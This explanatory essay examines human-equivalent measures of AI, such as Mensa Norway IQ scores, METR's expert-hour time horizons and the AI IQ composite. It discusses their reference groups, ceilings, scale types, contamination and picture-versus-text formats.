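# Measuring AI in Human Units: IQ Scores, Learning Time and Their Validity

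## What a human-equivalent unit is

A human-equivalent unit expresses a machine's performance or training as a human quantity, such as an IQ score, years of practice or a day of an expert's work. AI companies, journalists and forecasters all describe AI this way. The units differ widely in how people calculate them and what conclusions they support.

Three published examples show the range. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (ETtoday, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on an IQ test, higher than 99% of humans. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, was playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

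The IQ figure is a rank, meaning that the model got more right on one set of puzzles than nearly everybody in some group of people. The 180 years describe how much practice the program had, which doesn't show whether it was any good at Dota. The working week measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to do it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the methods page of the nonprofit that produces the figure. It doesn't mean that the model works on its own for a week, and AI systems usually finish the same task several times faster than the experts.

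### Why people want human units

Researchers usually measure AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare the systems that attempt it. A score of 62% means little to somebody who has not seen the questions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) said they developed METR's measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, because benchmark scores were rising fast but their real-world meaning was unclear.

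Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve, which makes forecasting difficult. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict how the systems of 2035 will score on a test hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written that test. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans gets around this by putting results from different tests on one axis. METR could plot GPT-2, which barely managed a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as a model that writes complex programs.

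A common axis also lets forecasters make predictions that others can check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the 12 hours literally (the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but a forecast in benchmark points would have been harder to make and much harder to explain.

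Human units also make AI progress easy to explain to the general public. The newsletter Understanding AI summarized the recent history of chatbots in terms of a programmer's time: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam counts METR's chart among the clearest ways anyone has found to communicate progress, despite thinking it badly misleading about real work. There is also no obvious alternative to human units. The computer scientist Hector Zenil, interviewed for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), remarked that all current definitions of intelligence start from human intelligence.

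### The parts of a conversion

Every human-equivalent unit is a conversion with three parts: a quantity measured on the machine, a human reference, and a rule that links the two.

| Statement | Measured on the machine | Human reference | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ of 136 | Right answers on a set of puzzles | The people whose results define the average | Points for distance from that average |
| 180 years of play a day | Game time, added up over many simultaneous games | One person playing in real time | One hour of game time counts as one hour of practice |
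| A working week | Success or failure on each task | Experts' times on the same tasks | The task length at which a fitted curve gives even odds of success |

In an IQ claim, the only measurement of the model is its number of correct answers on the test. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 got 25 of 35 questions right, which its headline presents as "smarter than 9 out of 10 people". Measuring a model in expert hours takes more steps. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on every task, gets human times for the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

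When people quote the number, they most often leave out the human reference. METR's experts are professionals with about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer and may take far less for someone familiar with the work. The reference is even weaker for the longest tasks. The working-week figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Faisal notes that most human times in the new set of tasks are estimates rather than measured times.

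The same test performance can produce very different scores, depending on the reference group and the conversion rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program solves 28 of the 40 puzzles on a test. Adults in general average 20, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 8, so the program is one standard deviation above their average. An IQ scale sets the average at 100 and gives 15 points to each standard deviation, so the program's IQ is 115. If the reference group is instead engineering students, who average 32 with a standard deviation of 4, the program is one standard deviation below average and its IQ is 85. A different rule could express the program's total as a percentage of the average adult's total, which would give a score of 140. All three scores are calculated correctly from the same 28 solved puzzles, so quoting one without its reference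 group and conversion rule leaves out most of the claim.

Real conversions change just as easily with the choice of test or counting rule. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public Mensa Norway test and 116 on questions that the website Tracking AI had kept offline. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline questions, so the two models' headline scores match even though GPT-5.6 is 20 points ahead on the offline questions. OpenAI Five controls a team of five characters, and OpenAI noted that its 180 years of play a day become about 900 if each character's play counts separately.

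For expert hours, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, tested how the results change if the human times are systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. It would not hold if METR's timed experts were stronger on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

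### What the numbers allow

Even a clear reference and a clear rule don't settle which arithmetic operations are valid on the resulting number. Temperature is the standard example, since 20°C is 10 degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot.

Someone who tests bathwater by hand can only rank baths from coolest to warmest. This ranking is an ordinal scale. A Celsius thermometer uses an interval scale, on which equal differences in degrees are equal differences in temperature, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero where none of the quantity is left. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it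 the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a difference of 3.5%.

Different claims about AI progress require different kinds of scale. "Model A is ahead of model B" requires only a scale that ranks models. "Progress is speeding up" requires equal intervals, because it compares this year's gain with last year's. "Twice as capable" requires a true zero.

A scale that doesn't meet the interval requirement can rank systems, but it can't show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose the best system scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, which looks like steady progress. The squares of those scores are 100, 400 and 900, which look like accelerating progress, and their logarithms are 1, 1.3 and 1.48, which look like slowing progress. All three versions rank the systems identically, so we can't tell which trend is right unless there is some reason to think that one version is proportional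 to ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every existing measure of AI has this problem, including IQ-like indices, because their makers stipulate the intervals.

People assume, without noticing, that the steps on a scale of intelligence are equal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written of "linearly increasing intelligence", and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner compared successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay that quotes both, objects that neither has shown that there is a single, evenly spaced line to extrapolate along. Even if that objection is right, one can still rank the models.

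Time has a true zero, so hours of expert work form a ratio scale: a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour one. But the scale measures the human's time, and the machine's ability may not grow in proportion to it. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) mistakenly turned METR's doubling chart into AI "getting twice as good" about every seven months. Lewis points out that if ability did grow in proportion, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. He concedes that this comparison may be unfair, because the estimates are so noisy at that length.

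The evidence from the shorter tasks is steadier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

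### How developers train these systems

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its computations depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of parameters.

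In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI Five learned Dota by reinforcement learning alone, while developers of language models add it after pretraining. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

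Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point, and the largest training runs take well over 10^25 of them. A machine's "experience" can mean tokens of text, which can be compared with the words a child hears; hours of play, which can be compared with a player's hours of practice; or FLOP, which can be compared with the activity of a brain over a lifetime.

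### Ability, experience and speed of learning

An IQ of 136 and a working week of expert labour both measure what a system can do now, while the 180 years a day measure how much experience went into making it. None of these figures measures how quickly a system learns something new. That requires unfamiliar material and a count of the attempts. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, does this by comparing the number of actions a system needs with the number a first-time human player needs.

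In people, high IQ scores and fast learning tend to go together, so they are easy to confuse. Everyone who takes an IQ test has had at most a few decades to prepare for it, so a person who does unusually well has probably learned faster than others from a roughly similar amount of experience. A machine's experience has no such limit. Its developers can get a high score by training it more, and no one can tell from the score alone whether they did.

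In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo makes a related distinction between skills, such as programming in Python, and the abilities that let someone acquire skills. He warns that categories drawn from human populations can group different things together only because they are correlated in our species. Chess is his example of a skill that revealed little about ability. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s, but they needed another 20 years and completely different methods to match people at Go. A strong chess player can start learning Go immediately, which the chess programs could not do.

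A system that needed a lot of training can still learn quickly afterwards. A language model pretrained on trillions of tokens can often pick up a new format from two or three examples in its prompt. Systems can also perform well despite needing a huge amount of practice. OpenAI Five played more Dota in a day than a person could in a lifetime, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions.

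## IQ scores, and what happens when a machine sits an IQ test

Psychologists first built intelligence tests to compare children with one another. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a set of short tasks to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. In 1908 they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who could do the eight-year-olds' tasks but not the nine-year-olds' had a mental age of eight.

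In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by their actual age, because a mental age of eight is ahead for a six-year-old but behind for an eleven-year-old. Lewis Terman, at Stanford, multiplied the result by 100 to remove the decimals. On this ratio IQ, an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten scores 100 × 10 / 8 = 125.

Ratio IQ doesn't work for adults because performance on the tasks stops improving around the end of adolescence. A 40-year-old who does as well as a typical 20-year-old would get an IQ of 50, even though that performance is normal for a 40-year-old. The ratio doesn't work for machines either, because a program has no meaningful age to divide by. Researchers can still give a program a mental age, and at least one early result was reported that way.

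Modern tests use the deviation IQ, which the American psychologist David Wechsler introduced in 1939. It sets the average score for a person's age group at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points.

A publisher finds the average and the standard deviation by giving the finished test to a sample of people who match the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Psychologists call this norming, and the sample becomes the reference population for everyone who takes the test later. The publisher ranks the results within each age group and gives each rank the IQ it would have on a bell curve. Someone who beats 84% of their age group gets 115, because 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the average. The scoring procedure produces the bell shape, so nobody knows whether the step from 100 to 115 represents the same difference in ability as the step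 from 130 to 145.

An IQ score does translate directly into a rank:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 1 in 120 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 155 | 3.67 | 1 in 8,000 |

IQ scores become rarer more quickly toward the top of the scale. A score of at least 115 is about three times rarer than a score of at least 100, while a score of at least 150 is 19 times rarer than a score of at least 136, though the gap is only 14 points.

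### Where the scores run out

When the makers of an IQ test set its scale, they probably haven't tested anyone with a score as rare as 1 in 2,300. The publisher of the WAIS-III, the third edition of Wechsler's adult test, normed it on 2,450 Americans in 13 age groups, none larger than 200. In a group of 200, one or two people should reach 136, and there is only about a one in four chance that anybody reaches 145. Publishers get the scores above that by extending the curve past their data, and they cap the scale where they no longer trust the curve. This cap is called the test's ceiling.

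This problem is worse on tests with few questions. Most headlines about AI and IQ come from one such test, Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test with 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes with one empty, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. Scores range from 85 to 145. Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one, and Mensa International, which hosts a version, calls it a practice test.

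In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Maxim Lott, who runs the website Tracking AI, puts 13 right answers at an IQ of 85. If all 35 right answers earn 145, the other 22 puzzles cover 60 points, or about 2.7 points each. Near the top, one lucky guess among six options can raise a score from about 142, which 1 in 390 people reach, to 145, which 1 in 740 reach.

Luck matters further down the scale too. A system with a 90% chance of solving any puzzle of this kind would average 31.5 right answers on a fresh set of 35, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 puzzles, or five IQ points. Two equally skilled systems could easily score 131 and 140, and a newspaper would report the first as smarter than 49 people in 50 and the second as smarter than 259 in 260.

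Some published claims put AI's IQ far above any test's ceiling. Thompson (2021), in *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a page he updated until 2025, puts that year's frontier models at an IQ of 195 or more. On the deviation scale, about 1 person in 8 billion would score that high, so a reference population of everyone alive would contain roughly one such person. Thompson himself notes that IQ scales become unreliable past about 155.

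### Programs written for the test

Computers were getting respectable IQ scores long before language models. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program of about 960 lines that did fairly well on many of the standard tests. Sanghi and Dowe wanted to show that a program with no intelligence at all could pass. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), the program used a "big-switch" approach. The programmers had studied certain kinds of IQ questions in advance and written a routine for each, and the program switched to whichever one fitted. For a number series like 3, 6, 12, 24, a routine might look for a constant difference between terms, then a constant ratio.

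IQ tests assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of specialised algorithms for answering common IQ questions, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out. Nobody needs to state this assumption when the test-taker is human, because someone who completes number series well has presumably done so with abilities that they also use elsewhere. A program may consist only of such algorithms, and could earn a decent IQ score while being close to useless outside the test.

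Gizmag reported that a program by Claes Strannegård at the University of Gothenburg scored 150 on the kinds of non-verbal problems found in IQ tests, more than a decade before any language model reached the same score. The program could not hold a conversation or write code, so two systems that both score 150 can differ enormously in what they can do.

The best-known mental age for a machine is that of ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. Researchers gave it the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children, and MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that it matched a four-year-old's score. Test-makers set separate norms for each age, so the same answers were average for a four-year-old but below average for children of five to seven. ConceptNet's performance was also very uneven, with better results on vocabulary than on questions about why people do things, which most four-year-olds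 find easy.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, issued a challenge. He, his editorial board and members of the field's international society would devise a unique set of intelligence tests to give a computer an actual IQ score. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, answered that the 960-line program had already done well on standard tests eight years earlier, and that this was a reason to distrust the tests when machines take them. *AI Evaluation* adds that Detterman's panel might be tempted to choose questions that machines find hard. Such a test would keep scores low for a while, but it would need replacing whenever machines improved.

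The objection applies less well to language models. Nobody programmed GPT-5.6 specifically to solve IQ puzzles, and it also writes software and answers medical questions. A high score from such a system is better evidence of broad ability than one from Sanghi and Dowe's program. It is still much weaker evidence than the same score from a person, because training can give a model narrow skills that a programmer would otherwise have to code by hand.

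### Language models on the Wechsler tests

Wechsler's tests are the ones clinical psychologists use, and a psychologist gives them one-to-one. In March 2023, Eka Roivainen, who works at a Finnish hospital, gave ChatGPT five verbal subtests from one of them, the WAIS-III, by pasting in the questions. They covered vocabulary, general knowledge, arithmetic, what two things have in common, and what to do in everyday situations. *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, his article in Scientific American, reports that ChatGPT got the maximum score on several subtests and a verbal IQ of 155, but then failed the riddle "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?"

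The score of 155, for example, is beyond the test's norms, because the entire norm sample of 2,450 people would be expected to include only about 0.3 people at that level. Roivainen's result supports the conclusion that ChatGPT reached or came near the top of these subtests, but it doesn't allow a finer comparison with very clever people.

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic attempt in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, adapting the fourth edition of the test, the WAIS-IV, for ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Most models scored above 130 for verbal comprehension, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet highest at 145, and four models scored 150 for working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, five of the six models that could take images scored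 between 50 and 58, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.

The working-memory scores are the least meaningful of these. In the Digit Span subtest, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it forwards, backwards or in numerical order. This is hard for people because they can't hear the digits again, but a language model can copy them from its prompt. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge this advantage for several of the tests they converted to text. Roivainen had left Digit Span out because, in his view, ChatGPT had no circuitry for briefly storing a number. All ten models repeated the longest forward string, nine digits, so the test couldn't show how much further they might have gone. Among people in their late twenties, 17.5% also reach nine digits.

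None of the ten models received an overall IQ, because the full score requires tests of processing speed and there was no fair way to give a chatbot a paper-and-pencil speed test. Even with a speed score, an average of 150 and 50 would not describe a model's performance in either area. A single number is useful for people because their scores on different subtests tend to rise and fall together.

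A model can also give different answers to the same question on different days. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, gave the two chatbots a vocabulary test three times. Both scored higher than about 95% of people and above the level of native speakers with a doctorate. But on 42% of the questions that came up more than once, the chatbots' answers differed between sessions, and some of the answers were not among the options. People's answers vary too, but a person who knows a word one day usually still knows it the next. Testers therefore have to run the test several times to get a stable score for a model.

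### Tracking AI

Most of the AI IQ scores in the news come from Tracking AI, the website where Lott quizzes AI models every day. The site initially focused on politics. Its stated purpose is to monitor bias in chatbots, and its other main quiz places them on a political compass.

In early 2024, Lott first gave the models the Mensa Norway puzzles as pictures, and every model failed. He noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle it had misread. To test reasoning separately from vision, he described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw them. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Claude 3, which came out while he was writing, became the first model to score above 100.

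Since Mensa Norway gives no score below 85, Lott extended the scale downwards at three points a question. With six options per question, blind guessing gets 5.8 answers right on average, 7.2 fewer than GPT-4's 13, which works out at an IQ of 63.5. An "IQ of 64" on this scale therefore means that the model did no better than chance. The score isn't comparable to that of a person with an IQ of 64, who can usually hold a conversation, travel alone and do many jobs.

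Tracking AI now averages each model's seven most recent attempts. CryptoSlate pointed out in April 2025 that the site published the scores without standard deviations or confidence intervals, and gave too little detail about the prompts and the conversion to IQ for others to reproduce the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of variation between a model's runs, but not the effect of which 35 puzzles are on the test, because every attempt uses the same ones.

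The top public scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025 and 135 in the ranking that Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) charted that June. In December, Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 and GPT-5.2 Thinking at 141. In early April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro and called it smarter than 99.96% of people.

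The Mensa Norway test can't give a score above 145, so an average of seven attempts can't exceed 145 either. Tracking AI must have been using its own conversion to get 147 and 150 at the top of the scale, as it does at the bottom. The percentage is correct for an IQ of 150, but it isn't based on the scores of any group of people.

Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), published the same month, also cites Tracking AI but reports a tie for first place at 145 between Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the version of GPT-5.4 Pro that is given the puzzles as images. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed at 141. The 150 and the 145 may belong to different versions of GPT-5.4 Pro, though Pulse calls 145 the highest score of any AI, which could not have been true while another version was at 150. A tie at 145 is what one would expect if both systems had reached the test's ceiling, because two systems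 that solve every puzzle get the same score even if one could have solved much harder ones.

Forecasts that ignore the ceiling soon go wrong. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš fitted straight lines to Tracking AI's best monthly scores from May 2024 to September 2025. Scores on the public Mensa Norway test had risen from about 80 to about 140, and the line reached 170 in September 2026, which is above the test's maximum score. A straight line also assumes that IQ points are equal steps, which the scale doesn't guarantee. The line for Tracking AI's second, unpublished test has been more accurate. It reached 140 in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 that year.

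### The same puzzles in words and in pictures

Most of these scores come from models that were given Lott's written descriptions of the puzzles instead of the images that people see. Scores from the two formats used to differ greatly. In April 2025, the text version of OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the 35 puzzles of the Mensa Norway test, well above the average person, while the version given the images scored 86, well below average.

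Describing a visual puzzle in words solves part of it. Suppose the first row of a grid shows three black triangles, each rotated a little further than the last. To describe the row, the writer has to decide that shape, colour and rotation are worth mentioning and leave out everything else. The reader of the description then only has to work out the rule, whereas a person looking at the picture has to pick out the relevant features first.

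Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a puzzle is presented as an image or as text. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, the classic puzzles of this type, to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes 140 Raven-type puzzles as images and 200 as strings of symbols. It argues that both formats measure the same thing, because fluid intelligence by definition doesn't depend on the medium. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) says only that a similar conversion, in which Webb and colleagues turned the matrices into grids of digits, "arguably" keeps the demands on reasoning.

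The argument from the definition is weak because the definition describes a perfect test of fluid intelligence, and these puzzles may not come close to one. When a model gains 36 points from a change of format, at least one of the two versions is also measuring something else, and Lott's own reading of GPT-4's answers suggests that it was the ability to see the pictures. The norms are also a problem, even for a model with better vision. The average of 100 comes from people who looked at pictures. Many of them would probably do worse if somebody read them nine descriptions in a row, so a model's score on the worded version has no proper human reference.

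*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes the widest comparison of formats, published in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine, and four colleagues gave 18 language models a self-scoring IQ test from 1996, with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions. They set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to zero so that it gave its most likely answer.

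The smallest models, with about seven billion parameters, scored between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones, and no model scored above 20% in the section that asks for a missing number.

The visual score of 103 is about average for an adult, but all 18 models got every question wrong in the section on counting shapes hidden inside a larger pattern. Average adults don't fail a whole type of question and make up for it by doing well on the others. Someone who saw only the total of 103 would wrongly expect the model to count overlapping triangles about as well as an average adult.

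A model's score also depended on its setup, so an IQ reported for "GPT-4" is the IQ of GPT-4 with a particular set of instructions. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered creative, precise and balanced modes, which ran on the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored highest, at up to 132. When models tried again after a second model criticised their answers, small models improved with a large critic, and large models got worse with a small one.

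The study came out in 2026, but it tested models from GPT-4's generation. The weakness it found with pictures has since shrunk, though whether it has gone depends on the kind of picture. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 on the actual Mensa Norway images, far beyond what any of the models in the study could have managed.

The best evidence on this comes from Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. Because the earlier Wechsler results had clustered at the top and bottom of the human scale, they built a new set of 428 questions in nine subtests, with a much higher ceiling. The memory tests, for example, use strings of up to 1,600 items, while the WAIS-IV stops at eight or nine. They gave the questions to six generations of Google's Gemini, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4.

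Two of the subtests allow an unusually clean comparison of words with pictures, because both use the same system of equations. In both, the task is to work out which shapes will balance a scale, given, for example, that two squares weigh as much as one triangle. One version describes the scales in plain English and the other shows them. The Gemini models came close to mastering the worded version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. They improved least at spotting what is missing from a picture, such as a detail that the researchers had erased from a computer-generated scene.

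Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limitation in how developers build these models, but they acknowledge that a shortage of suitable training images could produce the same pattern. Such a shortage would also explain why models now do so well on matrix puzzles. These are simple line drawings with a few standard rules, and a computer can generate them in any number. Pictures with a key detail missing take more work to make. The researchers generated theirs with an image model and then edited each one in Photoshop.

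### Leaked questions and practice

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. A contaminated model can answer correctly from memory, like a student who has already seen the exam paper. Anyone can open the Mensa Norway test online, and language models are trained on a large part of the public internet. Lott's 2024 post includes worked examples of his descriptions, so the wording of some puzzles has also been online since then.

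To deal with this, Lott made a second set of questions and kept them off the internet. The Deep Dive reports that OpenAI's o1 kept its large lead over other models on these questions, which suggests that its jump on the public test was more than memory. By April 2025, the offline test had 100 pattern-recognition questions, and CryptoSlate published scores for several models on both tests:

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
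|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro (text) | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro (vision) | 86 | 97 | −11 |

All four models that worked from text did better on the public questions, as one would expect if they had seen some of them before. Jaš adds that older models scored fairly well on the public test, whereas most of the top scorers on the offline test were very recent, which also suggests contamination.

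The difference doesn't measure contamination alone, though. The offline questions could be harder than the public ones, or the conversion to IQ stricter, and nobody outside the site can check. A uniformly harder test would lower all the scores by a similar amount, but the drops range from 9 points to 31. Contamination alone doesn't explain the results either, because the vision version of o1 Pro scored 11 points higher on the offline questions, which it could not have seen. Perhaps the offline pictures are easier to make out. With only 35 public puzzles, some of the spread will also be noise.

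GPT-4o has the largest difference in the table, at 31 points. It scored a near-average 95 on the public test but 64 offline, which is about what guessing earns on the public test. If guessing earns a similar score offline, GPT-4o had almost no ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles in April 2025, and its 95 came from familiar ones, so the public score alone would have greatly overstated its ability.

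Scores on the offline questions have also risen since then. The best was around 125 in September 2025, according to Jaš, and in March 2026 Diakov reported a model at the 98th percentile, equivalent to about 131. GPT-5.6's score of 136 continues the rise. Memorised answers to the Mensa Norway test can't explain this, so the models have become much better at solving unfamiliar puzzles of this type. The offline scores are better evidence for comparing models than anything on the public leaderboard.

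Keeping the questions off the internet doesn't keep them entirely secret, because Lott has to send them to the developer's servers each time he tests a commercial model. There is no evidence that any company has trained on them.

Practice on similar puzzles is a bigger problem. Even without Lott's questions, a developer could train a model on thousands of other matrix puzzles that use the same few kinds of rule, such as rotating a shape, adding dots or combining two figures into a third. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses 200 worded matrices generated by a program, and a developer could generate training material the same way. CryptoSlate notes that Tracking AI itself doesn't rule out this kind of familiarity with the format.

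The norms for IQ tests come from people who have seen such puzzles a few times at most. A person who had practiced on thousands would also score far above their usual level on a new set, and a psychologist who knew about the practice would not accept the result as their IQ.

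## Turning benchmark results into an IQ-like number

AI systems can also write software and prove theorems, so a score on 35 matrix puzzles covers very little of what they can do. Two projects instead combine each model's results on many AI benchmarks into one number. AI IQ, run by Ryan Shea, presents that number as an IQ. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, produces numbers that look like IQs but are not based on the IQ scale.

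### AI IQ

Shea, an engineer and investor who co-founded the blockchain platform Stacks, launched AI IQ in May 2026 with scores for more than 50 language models. At launch he used 12 benchmarks in four dimensions, according to VentureBeat:

| Dimension | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
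| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

For each benchmark, Shea drew a curve by hand that converts a percentage score into an "implied IQ". He averages the implied IQs within each dimension, then averages the four dimensions to get a model's final IQ. The abstract dimension has two benchmarks, both ARC-AGI tests, and the mathematical dimension has four, so each ARC-AGI test makes up an eighth of the final IQ and each mathematics test a sixteenth.

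Shea lowers the top of the curve for benchmarks he considers easy or likely to have leaked into training data, so a high score on them can't raise the total much. A model needs results in at least two of the four dimensions, and he fills in missing results with low values. This stops a developer from raising a model's IQ by leaving out its worst results, but it also means the IQ can go up just because somebody ran another test.

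The curves matter a great deal. Take an invented model with implied IQs of 130 in mathematics, 126 in programming and 128 in academic questions. In the abstract dimension it earns 130 on the harder benchmark and solves 90% of the easier one. Here are three possible curves for the easier benchmark, all of which start at an IQ of 70 for a score of zero:

| Curve for the easier benchmark | Implied IQ at 90% | Abstract dimension | Final IQ |
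|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line up to 150 | 142 | 136 | 130 |
| Up to 150, with most of the rise at the end | 126 | 128 | 128 |
| Straight line with a ceiling of 110 | 106 | 118 | 125.5 |

Twice as many people have an IQ of at least 125.5 as have an IQ of at least 130. The model's answers are the same in all three rows, and only one of the 12 curves has changed.

Unlike the publisher of an ordinary IQ test, Shea has no norm sample to determine the shape of his curves, so a score of 100 on AI IQ isn't the average of any group. The site calls IQ a metaphor and doesn't claim its scores are equivalent to human ones. It shows the shape of each curve but, as VentureBeat notes, not the raw data or the exact formulas, so outsiders can't check how a different curve would change the scores.

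The lack of a human sample is easiest to see at the bottom of the scale. AI IQ gives GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, a score of about 75, which 95% of people exceed. Yet Klein and Kovacs found that chatbots from roughly the same period had a larger vocabulary than 95% of people. Both results could be true of a system with uneven abilities, but no one would expect a person with an IQ of 75 to have such a large vocabulary.

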